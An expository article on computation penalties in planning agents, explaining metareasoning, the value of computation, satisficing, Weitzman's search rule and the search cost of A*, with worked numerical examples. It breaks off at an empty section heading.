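# Computation Penalties in Planning Agents and the Trade-off in Search Effort

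## Planning agents and the cost of thinking

A computation penalty lowers an agent's score for each unit of computation the agent uses. It applies mainly to planning agents, which compare the predicted results of possible courses of action before they act. Examples include a chess program and a delivery robot that works out a route before it sets off. Most of a planning agent's computation is search. The agent generates a possible plan, predicts how it would turn out, compares it with the best plan so far, and goes on to the next.

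Penalizing each step of that search gives the agent a reason to stop. Without a penalty, an agent may keep comparing plans long after the differences between them stop mattering, but a high penalty will make it settle for a plan that a little more search would have improved. The penalty also affects safety, because how far an agent searches affects which plans it finds, and some of those may score well on the agent's own measure while doing serious damage by the standards of the people it serves.

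### Searching through plans

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, describe an agent that arranges a custom holiday. The flights have to fit together, and the agent can book dinners and events only once it knows where the traveller is staying and when. If there are 12 outward flights, 12 return flights and 40 hotels, there are 5,760 combinations before any restaurants are added. The agent can predict how well a combination would suit the traveller and keep it if it beats the best one so far.

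Such an agent has to decide both which holiday to book and whether to try another hotel, look at a later flight, or stop and book. The first decision belongs to the object level, where the agent picks an action to carry out in the world. The second belongs to the meta level, where the agent picks what to compute next. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, phrase the two questions as "what should I do?" and "how should I decide what to do?". In their model, every meta-level move is a computation that changes only the agent's beliefs, except for the move that ends deliberation and starts action.

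### The penalised objective

Write V(p) for the value of the plan p that the agent finally chooses, N for the number of search steps it took before choosing, and c for the price of one step, in the same units as the value of a plan. An agent under a computation penalty tries to maximise

V(p) − c × N

Some invented numbers for the holiday show how much c matters. Suppose the best holiday found after checking 50 combinations is worth 80 points to the traveller, the best after 500 is worth 86, and the best of all 5,760 is worth 88.

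| Combinations examined | Value of best plan | Net value, c = 0.01 | Net value, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| 500 | 86 | 81 | 61 |
| 5,760 | 88 | 30.4 | −200 |

With no penalty on search, the agent should look at everything. At a penalty of 0.01, the middle row is the best of the three, and at 0.05 the agent should book after 50.

Horsch and Poole, in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, write the objective in the same form. They call a policy's value before subtracting the penalty for computation its object value, and its value afterward its comprehensive value. The comprehensive value can never exceed the object value, and the policy with the highest object value may not have the highest comprehensive value. Subtracting the penalty assumes that it can be separated from the value of the answer, an assumption Horsch and Poole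 call separability. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, allowed for cases in which the two depend on each other. A constant penalty per step is a further simplification, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) acknowledge of their own model in *Selecting Computations*.

In that model, when the agent stops searching, it takes the action with the highest expected utility on the evidence it has gathered. This comparison does not depend on c, because the agent has already done the computation to find the candidates. A computation penalty therefore changes how long the agent searches, and so which plans it finds, but does not make it prefer one of those plans to another.

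Poole and Mackworth graph the trade-off for an agent running an anytime algorithm, which can return its best solution so far at any moment and tends to return better ones if it has longer. A rising line shows the quality that the current solution would have had if the agent had acted on it at time zero. A falling line shows the penalty for waiting, which is proportional to the time taken. The sum of the two is the net value of acting at each moment. In their example, the net value peaks at about 2.5 time units, so the agent should compute until then and act. If it stops at 3.5, it does worse than at the peak but still better than if it had acted on its first guess, which carried almost no penalty. After about 4.3 units, the penalty exceeds the gain in quality, and the agent does worse than with its first guess.

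The graph penalizes delay. For a machine that works at a steady pace, this is equivalent to a penalty per step, and c is the slope of the falling line. A steeper slope either makes the best stopping time earlier or leaves it unchanged. Poole and Mackworth add that real quality tends to improve in jumps and that the penalty for waiting is rarely linear, since it usually depends on deadlines the agent may not know. A harder problem is that an agent partway along the rising line typically does not know how much a little more reasoning would help, whereas someone looking at the finished graph can see that the best stopping time is 2.5.

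### Budgets and the cost of carrying out a plan

People easily confuse a computation penalty with a fixed budget, which also limits search. With a budget of 500 combinations, the holiday agent can examine up to 500 and has no reason to stop at 50, even if the first 50 were all much alike. A computation penalty sets no fixed number. The agent stops early when it expects little from further search and continues when it expects a lot.

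A penalty on each computation therefore doesn't guarantee an upper limit on any single search. Hay and colleagues construct a case with two actions. The agent knows that the first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the agent can run simulations to find out which. If the penalty per simulation is small enough, the best policy is to keep simulating as long as the numbers of successes and failures stay nearly equal, which can go on for any length of time. Longer runs are exponentially less likely, so the expected number of simulations is finite, but there is no maximum. A designer who needs a hard limit has to add one. Hay and colleagues note that a deadline or budget can be added to their model as an extra constraint. In one experiment, Callaway and colleagues penalized each computation and also limited the agent to 29 computations.

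The cost of carrying out a plan is separate from the penalty for the computation used to find it. Callaway and colleagues use the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. She can simulate the damage to each city, but each simulation takes time, and she has little. Evacuating a city is expensive, but failing to evacuate one that the tornado then hits is worse. The value of the plan, V(p), includes both of these costs, while a separate term, c, penalizes each simulation. Evacuating everyone is a very expensive plan that takes no search to find, whereas finding the cheapest safe plan may take many simulations.

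A gambler who tries out slot machines has to play them for real, and loses more money learning about a bad machine than a good one. Hay and colleagues point out that the computation needed to simulate an action, by contrast, usually doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, so an agent can examine a disastrous plan as easily as a harmless one.

### From satisficing to metareasoning

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) objected to the idea that decision-makers survey every option and pick the best. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex. In his alternative, now known as satisficing, the decision-maker sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. Simon also tried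 a version of the idea on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines because he looked for a good move instead of the best one.

Simon considered an objective close to the penalised one. He wrote that if pay-offs and the cost of discovering alternatives were measurable in the same units, one could rank options by a weighted sum of the two and speak of an optimal degree of persistence. He set the idea aside because a living creature does not generally know these costs. The designer of an artificial agent can remove part of this difficulty by setting the penalty for search, but the agent still has to estimate what further search would bring.

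The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that the statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour itself takes time and effort. Leonard Savage later gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The standard theory of rational choice would require them to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. Good nevertheless distinguished type I rationality, which maximises expected utility without regard to the cost of deliberation, from type II rationality, which includes that cost. He also proposed using type II rationality to control search in chess.

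In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers turned this into working methods. Horvitz considered a physician who is worse off for having to wait for an expert system's advice, and may be worse off again if she cannot follow the reasoning behind it. These drawbacks arise from the clinic itself, but a designer may set a computation penalty higher than any real drawback of computing to make the agent search less. In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the choice of computations as a decision problem in its own right, which they called metareasoning. Their agent estimates the value of each possible computation, which is the improvement it expects in its final decision minus the penalty for computing, and acts when no computation has a positive value. They applied the method to Othello with encouraging results, according to Hay and colleagues.

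### Four standards of rationality

By the 1990s people were using "rational" for several different things. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separated four of them.

Under the classical standard of perfect rationality, an agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. It need not know everything, because expected utility is based on its own beliefs. But choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, so no agent in a non-trivial environment can meet this standard.

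An agent has calculative rationality if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. A chess program can satisfy this definition and still be useless. Russell and Subramanian remark that it will find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Metalevel rationality is an interpretation of Good's type II rationality. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action it leads to. Given a time limit for each move, a chess program of this kind would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it could reach in time. But working out which positions to examine also takes time, and is often harder than the chess problem itself.

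Bounded optimality evaluates an agent's program rather than its individual decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. Russell and Subramanian define their architectures as able to run only a finite set of programs, so at least one program always meets this standard for a given machine. They note that bounded optimality coincides with metalevel rationality when the designer has to prepare for only one decision in one situation.

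The penalised objective V(p) − c × N belongs with metalevel rationality and shares its difficulty. If N counts only steps of search through plans, the penalty leaves out the effort of deciding whether to search, and a system could compute heavily at the meta level without affecting its score. Horsch and Poole's formula has this gap because its penalty covers only object-level computation. In practice, they make the meta-level estimate so simple that it takes negligible computation.

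### Where a penalty can sit

A designer can include the computation penalty in the agent's own utility function, so that the agent decides case by case whether more search is worthwhile. With this design, the holiday agent stops sooner when the hotels are all similar, and if its owner raises c, it searches less starting with the next trip.

Developers can also include a penalty for computation in the reward used to train a system. Callaway and colleagues trained a procedure for choosing computations on a reward that subtracts the same amount for each one. The LessWrong post *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute* describes a similar method for language models, in which the training reward penalises unnecessary reasoning. The models reportedly wrote roughly 20–37% fewer tokens (word pieces) while maintaining their performance. A system trained this way may continue to stop early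 after training without calculating any penalty when it runs.

Finally, designers can apply the penalty when they select programs. They run several candidates, subtract a penalty from each one's score for the computation it used, and keep the program with the highest result. This approach is closest in spirit to bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian justify on the practical ground that designers control programs directly, and control actions and computations only through them. The selected program may contain no representation of the penalty, in which case raising c has no effect until the designers select again.

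## When another step of search is worth its price

Another step of search is worthwhile if it improves the agent's decision, on average, by more than the penalty for the computation. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give the example of an investor who can buy a bond or a stock. The bond pays 1 for certain. The stock pays 3 with probability 2/3 and loses 4 with probability 1/3, so it is worth 2/3 on average, and an investor who has to choose now should take the bond. An investor who could first find out which way the stock will go would buy the stock if it will gain and the bond if it won't, and would make 7/3 on average. That is 4/3 more than the bond pays, so if finding out takes an hour of computation, the hour is worthwhile as long as the penalty for it is below 4/3.

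All of that improvement comes from the chance that the computation will change the investor's choice. If the bond paid 4, they would buy it whatever the result, and even a computation with a very small penalty would be a waste.

### The value of computation

Write U(b) for the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs, b. A computation will change those beliefs to b′, and the agent cannot tell in advance exactly how. If it intends to act straight after the computation, the value of computing is

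E[U(b′)] − U(b) − c

where E is the average over the results that the agent considers possible. For the investor this is 7/3 − 1 − c. The improvement, E[U(b′)] − U(b), is never negative by the agent's own estimate, because the agent can always stick with its original choice. Only the price can make a computation not worth doing.

This formula gives the one-step, or myopic, value of computation. The full definition, which Callaway and colleagues take from Russell and Wefald, is the expected improvement from doing this computation and then choosing any further computations optimally, minus the penalties for all of these computations.

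The two versions can differ greatly. Halpern and Pass describe a safe that has a combination of 40 binary digits and contains a secret number worth a million dollars. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination reveals nothing about the secret number, so an agent that had to guess the number immediately would be no better off. But knowing those digits reduces the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, which may make the safe worth opening.

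### Search as a decision process

Hay and colleagues model search as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The states usually describe the world, but in a metalevel decision process they describe the agent's beliefs, and the actions are computations.

Suppose an agent has two options. A familiar action succeeds half the time, and an untried action has a success rate that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate the untried action, with a penalty of c per run.

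| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | What the agent believes about its options | After s simulated successes and f failures, it estimates the untried action's success rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) |
| Computation | A step that changes beliefs and nothing else | One more simulation |
| Transition | The chance of each new belief state | The next simulation succeeds with a probability equal to the current estimate |
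| Reward for computing | The penalty | −c per simulation |
| Stop action | Ends the search and pays the expected value of the best action | The larger of 1/2 and the current estimate |

If the agent stops at once, it gets 1/2. If it runs one simulation first, half the time the simulation succeeds, the estimate for the untried action rises to 2/3, and the agent picks that action. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent picks the familiar action, which gives 1/2. The average is 7/12, an improvement of 1/12, so the first simulation is worth running if c is below about 0.083.

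Later simulations move the estimate less and less. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy here never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when the penalty per simulation, c, is 0.01. The limit depends on the agent's starting beliefs. There is no limit in their other example, described earlier, where the untried action has only two possible success rates.

Over a whole search, the expected rewards add up to the penalised objective, V(p) − c × N.

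### The ticket machine

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post about limiting how hard an agent optimises, describes a case simple enough to solve completely. A machine prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The player pays c for each ticket, buys as many as they like, and cashes in only the highest. In the planning version, each ticket is a plan, the number is the plan's value, and c is the penalty for generating and evaluating it. The agent starts with a default plan and can carry out only plans it has evaluated.

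Suppose the best ticket so far is x. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x. When it does, it falls on average halfway between x and 1, which is an improvement of (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2

The draw is worth its price when (1 − x)²/2 is greater than c, or equivalently when

x < 1 − √(2c)

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold. The player should keep drawing until a ticket reaches it, then cash that ticket in. Each ticket reaches the threshold with probability √(2c), so the player draws 1/√(2c) tickets on average. The average value of the ticket they cash in is halfway between the threshold and 1.

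| Price c | Stopping threshold | Average number of draws | Average ticket cashed in | Average total paid | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

At a penalty of 0.5 per step, the expected benefit of the first search step equals the penalty, so the agent gains nothing by searching. Above that penalty, it should go straight to its default plan. Lower in the table, cutting the penalty by a factor of 100, from 0.005 to 0.00005, makes the search only ten times as long. To double the length of the search, a designer has to divide the penalty by four.

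Hay and colleagues prove a general limit on the average length of a search. It cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by c, the penalty per computation. The value of perfect information is the improvement the agent would get from knowing everything its computations could reveal. For a player who starts with nothing, this would be 1, so the limit is 1/c. With a penalty of 0.005, the limit is 200 draws, far above the actual average of 10.

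In every row, the net value equals the threshold. The same equality holds for a house seller who gets one offer a day and loses c for each day of waiting, a problem that *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) works through. The seller should take the first offer that at least matches what they could expect to make, after waiting costs, by starting again. This seller can calculate an acceptable price from the cost of waiting and the range of likely offers, whereas Simon's house seller already had one in mind.

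According to the post, the ticket player "is still just maximising" expected payoff, with the cost of the tickets included. At a price of 0.02, it behaves like a satisficer that takes the first ticket above 0.8. Unlike a satisficer with a fixed threshold, however, the player adjusts its threshold when the price or the range of ticket values changes. If the price falls to 0.005, the player holds out for 0.9. If the price stays at 0.02 but the tickets run from 0 to 10, the threshold rises to about 9.4 and the player draws about 16 tickets on average. A satisficer with a fixed threshold of 0.8 would accept more than nine in ten of the new tickets. A given price therefore restrains search less when more is at stake.

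### When looking one step ahead is enough

The threshold comes from comparing stopping now with drawing exactly one more ticket. This comparison ignores the option of drawing two more, or twenty, but two results from Hay and colleagues show why it still gives the right answer.

If the expected gain from one more computation exceeds its penalty, the best policy is to continue, since the agent could do that one computation and then stop. An expected gain below the penalty only guarantees that stopping is best if it would also be below the penalty in every belief state the agent could reach from here. The ticket machine meets this condition. The player's best ticket never gets worse, so the expected gain from another draw never increases, and once it drops below c it stays there. Probability theorists call this the monotone case, and *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026)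 restates the general theorem that looking one step ahead is optimal in this case.

The argument depends on the player knowing the distribution of the tickets. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (Lehrer and Li, 2026) separates two effects of each new draw. A better fallback makes further search less valuable, but learning about the distribution may make it more valuable. Suppose the player holds a 0.9 and thinks there is a 1% chance that the tickets run up to 10 instead of 1. The expected gain from one more draw is about 0.05. If the next ticket is a 3, the player has a better fallback but also knows that the tickets go up to 10, so the expected gain from another draw rises to 2.45.

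Lehrer and Li found that the one-step rule can become optimal again if the player can read the number only on tickets that beat the current best. Under mild conditions on the possible distributions, the good news a high number brings about the remaining tickets can then no longer outweigh the better fallback it provides. A planner that abandons a plan as soon as it falls behind the best one so far gets roughly this kind of information.

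The draws also have to be independent. If good plans come in clusters, finding one makes nearby plans look more promising, so the expected gain from another draw can also rise.

Finally, the player has to be able to keep earlier tickets. Otherwise, the one-step rule compares the ticket in hand with the average value of a new one minus its price, so at c = 0.02 the player would accept anything above 0.48. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* shows that the best threshold is the same whether or not the searcher can go back to earlier offers, so the player should still hold out for 0.8. Losing earlier options is rarely a problem for a planning program, which can store its best plan so far. When the conditions fail, the one-step rule may stop too early, but it never continues when the best policy would stop.

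### Options with different prices and prospects

Every ticket costs the same and has the same chances, but plans usually differ in both. A planner may be able to check one idea in a moment and need a long simulation for another. Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in 1979. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes it as a search through closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost and known distribution of prizes, the prizes are independent, and the searcher keeps one prize from the opened boxes.

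Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation value, σ, which solves

c = E[max(v − σ, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box and v is the prize inside. This is the fallback value at which opening the box would just break even. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box. If two boxes have the same reservation value, either can go first, as *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) notes. For the ticket machine, the equation becomes c = (1 − σ)²/2, so each ticket's reservation value is the threshold 1 − √(2c).

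In Weitzman's example, box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. A is cheaper to open, has the higher average prize (77.5 against 48) and is less risky. But A's reservation value σ is 70, which solves 15 = 0.5 × (100 − σ), and B's is 140, which solves 20 = 0.2 × (240 − σ), so the searcher should open B first.

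If the searcher opens B first, they can stop after one box whenever B contains 240, and their expected net value is 78. If they open A first, they always go on to open B, because even a prize of 100 is below B's reservation value. They then pay 35 every time and net 75 on average.

Beyhaghi and Cai also describe a later proof, by Kleinberg and colleagues, that no policy can do better than Weitzman's. In the proof, each prize is capped at its box's reservation value. No policy can average more than a searcher would by seeing all the capped prizes for free and taking the highest, and Weitzman's rule reaches that average. In the example, the capped prizes are 55 or 70 for A and 0 or 140 for B, so the average of the highest is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78.

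A computation penalty can change the order of the search as well as its length. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 20 for opening each box. A's reservation value falls to 42.5, and B's falls further, to 40. The agent should now open A first. Either prize in A is worth more than 40, so the agent should then stop without opening B, the long shot that was worth examining before the penalty.

Weitzman's searcher has to open a box before taking the prize, but a planning agent may be able to act on a plan it has never simulated. In that case, according to *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), the best order for examining two options can depend on what the agent finds in a third. The agent can still get at least half of the best possible payoff with a simple policy, which is to either follow Weitzman's rule or take the option with the highest average value unexamined, whichever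 is better on average.

Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best action to simulate first depends on the value of another action, so no method that scores each action separately can get the order right in every case. A risky action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, a steadier one is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and a third has a known value. Each simulation reveals the exact value of one action and reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. If the third action is very bad, the agent should simulate the risky action first, because it would choose the steadier one even if that turned out to be worth only 0.25. If the third action is worth 1, the agent should simulate the steadier action first, because it would switch to the third if the steadier one turned out to be worth 0.25.

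Weitzman also expected his rule to fail in some cases where the searcher can collect part of a reward before the search ends, as *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) recounts. An agent that starts carrying out a plan while still comparing alternatives may be in this position.

### The cost of deciding how much to think

In the ticket machine, deciding whether to continue takes almost no computation because the agent works out the threshold once and then compares each ticket with it. In the example with the familiar and untried actions, Hay and colleagues show that the agent can work out the best policy in time proportional to 1/c². If the penalty c falls by a factor of ten, working out when to stop may take a hundred times as long. A lower penalty therefore leads to more computation both in the search and in deciding how long to search.

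In general the decision can be much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, studied three versions of it and found that all are at least NP-hard. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem without its running time growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

One version of the problem is how to divide computing time between tasks. A newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities before 5am, and it knows exactly how much each extra hour of computing would save in each city. If it has five hours, it should spend three on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. If it has six, it should spend them all on the third city, for a saving of 4. The best six-hour schedule gives no time to the cities in the best five-hour schedule, so the company can't find it by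 adding one hour at a time. An efficient method exists if each city's returns diminish steadily, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often have a setup phase that produces no improvement, which violates this condition.

In another version, the agent must choose which actions to evaluate. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, but has time for only some of the tests that would show where the metal is. Choosing the first test is NP-hard even when every site has at most one test and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

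In the remaining version, a robot has to work out what situation it is in. It has reached a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and must choose which questions to investigate before it moves. This problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which is thought to be harder still.

All three results assume a fixed limit on deliberation. Conitzer and Sandholm left open how hard the problem is when deliberation instead reduces the agent's payoff. Research on Weitzman's problem, in which every inspection reduces the searcher's payoff, has since partly answered this question. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the searcher may take a box without opening it.

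Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, proved a result that at first looks more encouraging. Their agent has a single planning algorithm. At each moment it either runs the algorithm for one more instruction or takes the action the algorithm currently recommends. Thinking has a downside because the world keeps changing in the meantime. A drone, for example, has to use power to hover while it plans. Lin and colleagues show that finding the best schedule of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than running the planning algorithm to the end.

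This result is consistent with Conitzer and Sandholm's because their agents have to choose among many possible computations, while the agent studied by Lin and colleagues only has to decide whether to continue with one. The result also compares the difficulty of metareasoning with that of solving the whole planning problem, which may itself be extremely hard. In the proof, the agent runs the planner until it finishes, records every stage, and then works out when it would have been best to stop, by which point it has already done the planning that stopping early would have avoided. The theorem also assumes that the planner is deterministic, always finishes, and goes through stages that the agent knows in advance.

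Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical. The agent would have to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, that decision would itself take computation, and so on without end. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, adds that an agent with a good planner would often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would reach the same plan after more computation. A little metareasoning may still be better than either.

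Practical systems therefore use estimates. Lin and colleagues have their agent assume that each step of thinking will be its last, and repeat the calculation at every step. Callaway and colleagues use two limits on the improvement from the best sequence of computations, which is at least the improvement from a single computation and at most the value of perfect information. For a ticket player holding 0.8, these limits are 0.02 and 0.2. Their trained procedure estimates the value of a computation from a weighted mixture of such quantities. When it had to decide how much evidence to gather before a yes-or-no prediction, it scored at most 5.19% below the best possible policy, and the gap was largest when the computation penalty was lowest.

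Estimates that take little computation can also work when there is a deadline. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) studied robots that have to find a plan and carry it out in time, and proved that dividing the planning effort optimally is NP-hard. In their experiments, a simple heuristic method did almost as well as a tree search that took far longer.

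### How a price changes the rational choice

In Halpern and Pass's decision theory, the agent chooses a whole algorithm in advance instead of choosing one computation at a time. Its utility depends on both the algorithm's answer and the computation used. In their main example, the agent receives a number below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) and must either pass or say whether the number is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. An algorithm that finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million) has no computation penalty, while a slower one has a penalty of 10.

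Suppose the agent has an algorithm that is always right but always takes too long. Running it earns a reward of 10 minus a slowness penalty of 10, for a total of 0. Passing immediately earns 1, so the agent should pass. Without the penalty, it should run the slow algorithm and collect 10. The two choices are equally good when the penalty is 9.

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) uses the same example to explain why a quick, imperfect method can be rational. If a fast test gives the correct answer for a fraction q of the numbers and passes on the rest, its expected utility is 10q + (1 − q), or 1 + 9q, which is higher than the 1 from always passing. If the test can settle 30% of the numbers, its expected utility is 3.7, and the slow algorithm is better only if the penalty for being slow is below 6.3.

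The best algorithm also depends on which numbers the agent expects. Roughly 96% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are not prime, so if the number is chosen at random, an algorithm that always outputs "not prime" does nearly as well as a perfect one. Halpern and Pass estimate that learning a fast and reliable test would be worth close to 9 if prime and non-prime numbers are equally likely.

Whether a particular number is prime is a mathematical fact, like Savage's digit of pi. An agent that already knew all such facts could pick the algorithm that prints the right answer immediately. Halpern and Pass avoid this by letting the agent assign some probability to mathematically impossible states, such as one where 91 is prime. The agent can then be unsure whether an algorithm's answer will be right and how long the algorithm will take. They assume the agent already has these probabilities, and acknowledge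 that working them out would also take computation.

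## Equivalent plans and search that goes on too long

If two plans are worth the same to an agent, comparing them cannot improve its decision. Without a computation penalty, the agent has no reason either to stop comparing or to continue, so it may work through every equivalent plan before it acts. Any positive penalty, however small, gives it a reason to stop, because each comparison then has negative net value.

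This helps directly only if the agent can tell that the plans are equivalent, which is often harder than finding one of them.

### What makes two plans equivalent

Two plans p and q are goal-equivalent if both reach the goal. They have equal utility if V(p) = V(q), where V includes the cost of carrying out the plan. They are equivalent within a margin δ if their values differ by at most δ. Two plans can meet one of these definitions but not another, as in this invented example of a robot that has to bring a parcel to a customer's door.

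| Plan | Reaches the goal? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the main road | Yes | 80 |
| Take the canal path | Yes | 80 |
| Take the ring road | Yes | 79.5 |
| Take the hill road | Yes | 60 |
| Leave the parcel with a neighbour | No | 80 |

All four routes are goal-equivalent, though the hill road is worth 20 points less than the main road because it drains the battery. Leaving the parcel with a neighbour doesn't achieve the goal but is worth as much as the main road. The ring road is worth slightly less than the main road, but the two are equivalent within a margin of 1. An agent that maximises V(p) − c × N compares plans only by value, so it should be indifferent between the main road, the canal path and the neighbour.

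Many planning programs have worked with goals alone. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed 67 papers from three planning conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 defined success only as reaching a goal. By this definition, any two plans that reach the goal are equally good, even if one is wasteful. A user cannot tell such a program to run some errands but save fuel. Haddawy and Hanks show that maximising the probability of reaching a goal always agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility has just two values, one for success and one for failure.

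A bare goal has the advantage that it can end a search without a computation penalty, because once the agent has a plan that is certain to succeed, no other plan can beat it. If success is never certain, however, the agent may keep looking for a plan that raises its chances from 99% to 99.1%.

Two plans that are each equivalent to a third within a margin may not be equivalent to each other. With a margin of 1, a plan worth 79 is equivalent to plans worth 80 and 78, but those two differ by more than the margin. An agent that accepts any plan within the margin of its current one could therefore end up with a much worse plan through repeated replacements.

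Two plans can also have the same expected value without being equivalent. Suppose each of two roads takes either 10 or 30 minutes, with equal probability and independently of the other. Both take 20 minutes on average, but a driver who checks both and takes the faster one averages 15. If the same traffic jam affects both roads equally, checking saves nothing. An agent knows that comparing two plans is pointless only if it knows that their values will stay equal whatever it learns, which it cannot infer from equal estimates.

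### Ten errands in any order

Suppose a household robot has ten errands, each of which takes one action and doesn't affect the others. The robot can do them in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, all worth the same. A program that builds plans one errand at a time and treats every sequence as new would generate 9,864,101 partial and complete sequences, including the empty one it starts from.

Most of these plans are effectively duplicates. Watering the plants and then posting a letter leaves the robot with the same errands still to do as doing the two in the reverse order. The remaining work depends only on which errands the robot has finished, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of finished errands. A program that merges duplicates therefore has at most 1,024 states to examine.

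### Finding a plan and proving it best

The robot could find a best plan at once by working down its list. Proving that no other plan is better takes more search. *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* (Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati, 2011) calls these two parts of a search discovery and proof.

Cushing and colleagues consider a problem whose two best plans have 10 actions and 1,000 actions. The longer plan may still have the lower total cost, because its actions may cost less. They note that with b choices at each step, a breadth-first search, which tries all the shorter plans before any longer one, finds the ten-action plan in time proportional to b¹⁰. To prove which plan is better, a planner with no special knowledge of the problem has to find the longer plan as well, which takes time proportional to b¹⁰⁰⁰. With two choices at each step, the planner would search about a thousand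 sequences to find the ten-action plan and about 10³⁰¹ to prove which plan is better.

Suppose an agent has found the ten-action plan and thinks there is a 50% chance that the longer plan is worth 10 points more. Finishing the search would improve its decision by 5 points on average, so it is not worthwhile if the penalty per sequence is above about 5 × 10⁻³⁰¹. If the ten-action plan is the best, finishing the search would prove this but would not change the agent's choice.

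A*, a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost plan, proves that its plan is optimal as part of the search. For each partial plan, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. It then expands the partial plan with the lowest total by generating every way to continue it by one action. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete plan that A* selects has the lowest possible cost. But before stopping, A* has to expand every state whose estimated total is below the cost of the best plan, since any of them might lead to a lower-cost plan.

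A* can search for a long time even when its estimates are nearly perfect. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, studied A* with estimates that were never off by more than a small constant. In the standard Gripper problem, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With an estimate one action too low, A* must expand 125 states for 4 balls and 5,046,269 for 16. When the number of balls is even, about half of all reachable states lie on some optimal plan, because the robot can carry the balls in almost any order. Planners that accept any successful plan solve all 20 problems in the standard Gripper set in a few milliseconds, whereas neither of two leading optimal planners could solve more than 8.

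Helmert and Röger conclude that the main difficulty is proving that no shorter plan exists. They prove that search effort grows exponentially for some families of problems, including some with many independent parts. Their measurements on standard test problems clearly confirm this growth for Gripper and an elevator problem, but are less conclusive for stacking blocks and logistics.

The errands show the same effect on a small scale. The table lists how many states A* expands if it merges duplicates and stops as soon as a complete plan ties for the lowest estimated total.

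| Estimate of the errands remaining | Which tied state A* expands first | States expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The one with the fewest errands remaining | 10 |
| Exact | The oldest | 1,014 |
| One too low | Any rule | 1,023 |

If the estimate is exact, every state has an estimated total of 10 actions, the true length of the plan, so A* can go straight to a complete plan. If the estimate is one too low, every unfinished state has an estimated total of 9, and A* has to expand all 1,023 of them to rule out a nine-action plan.

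### Ties and very cheap actions

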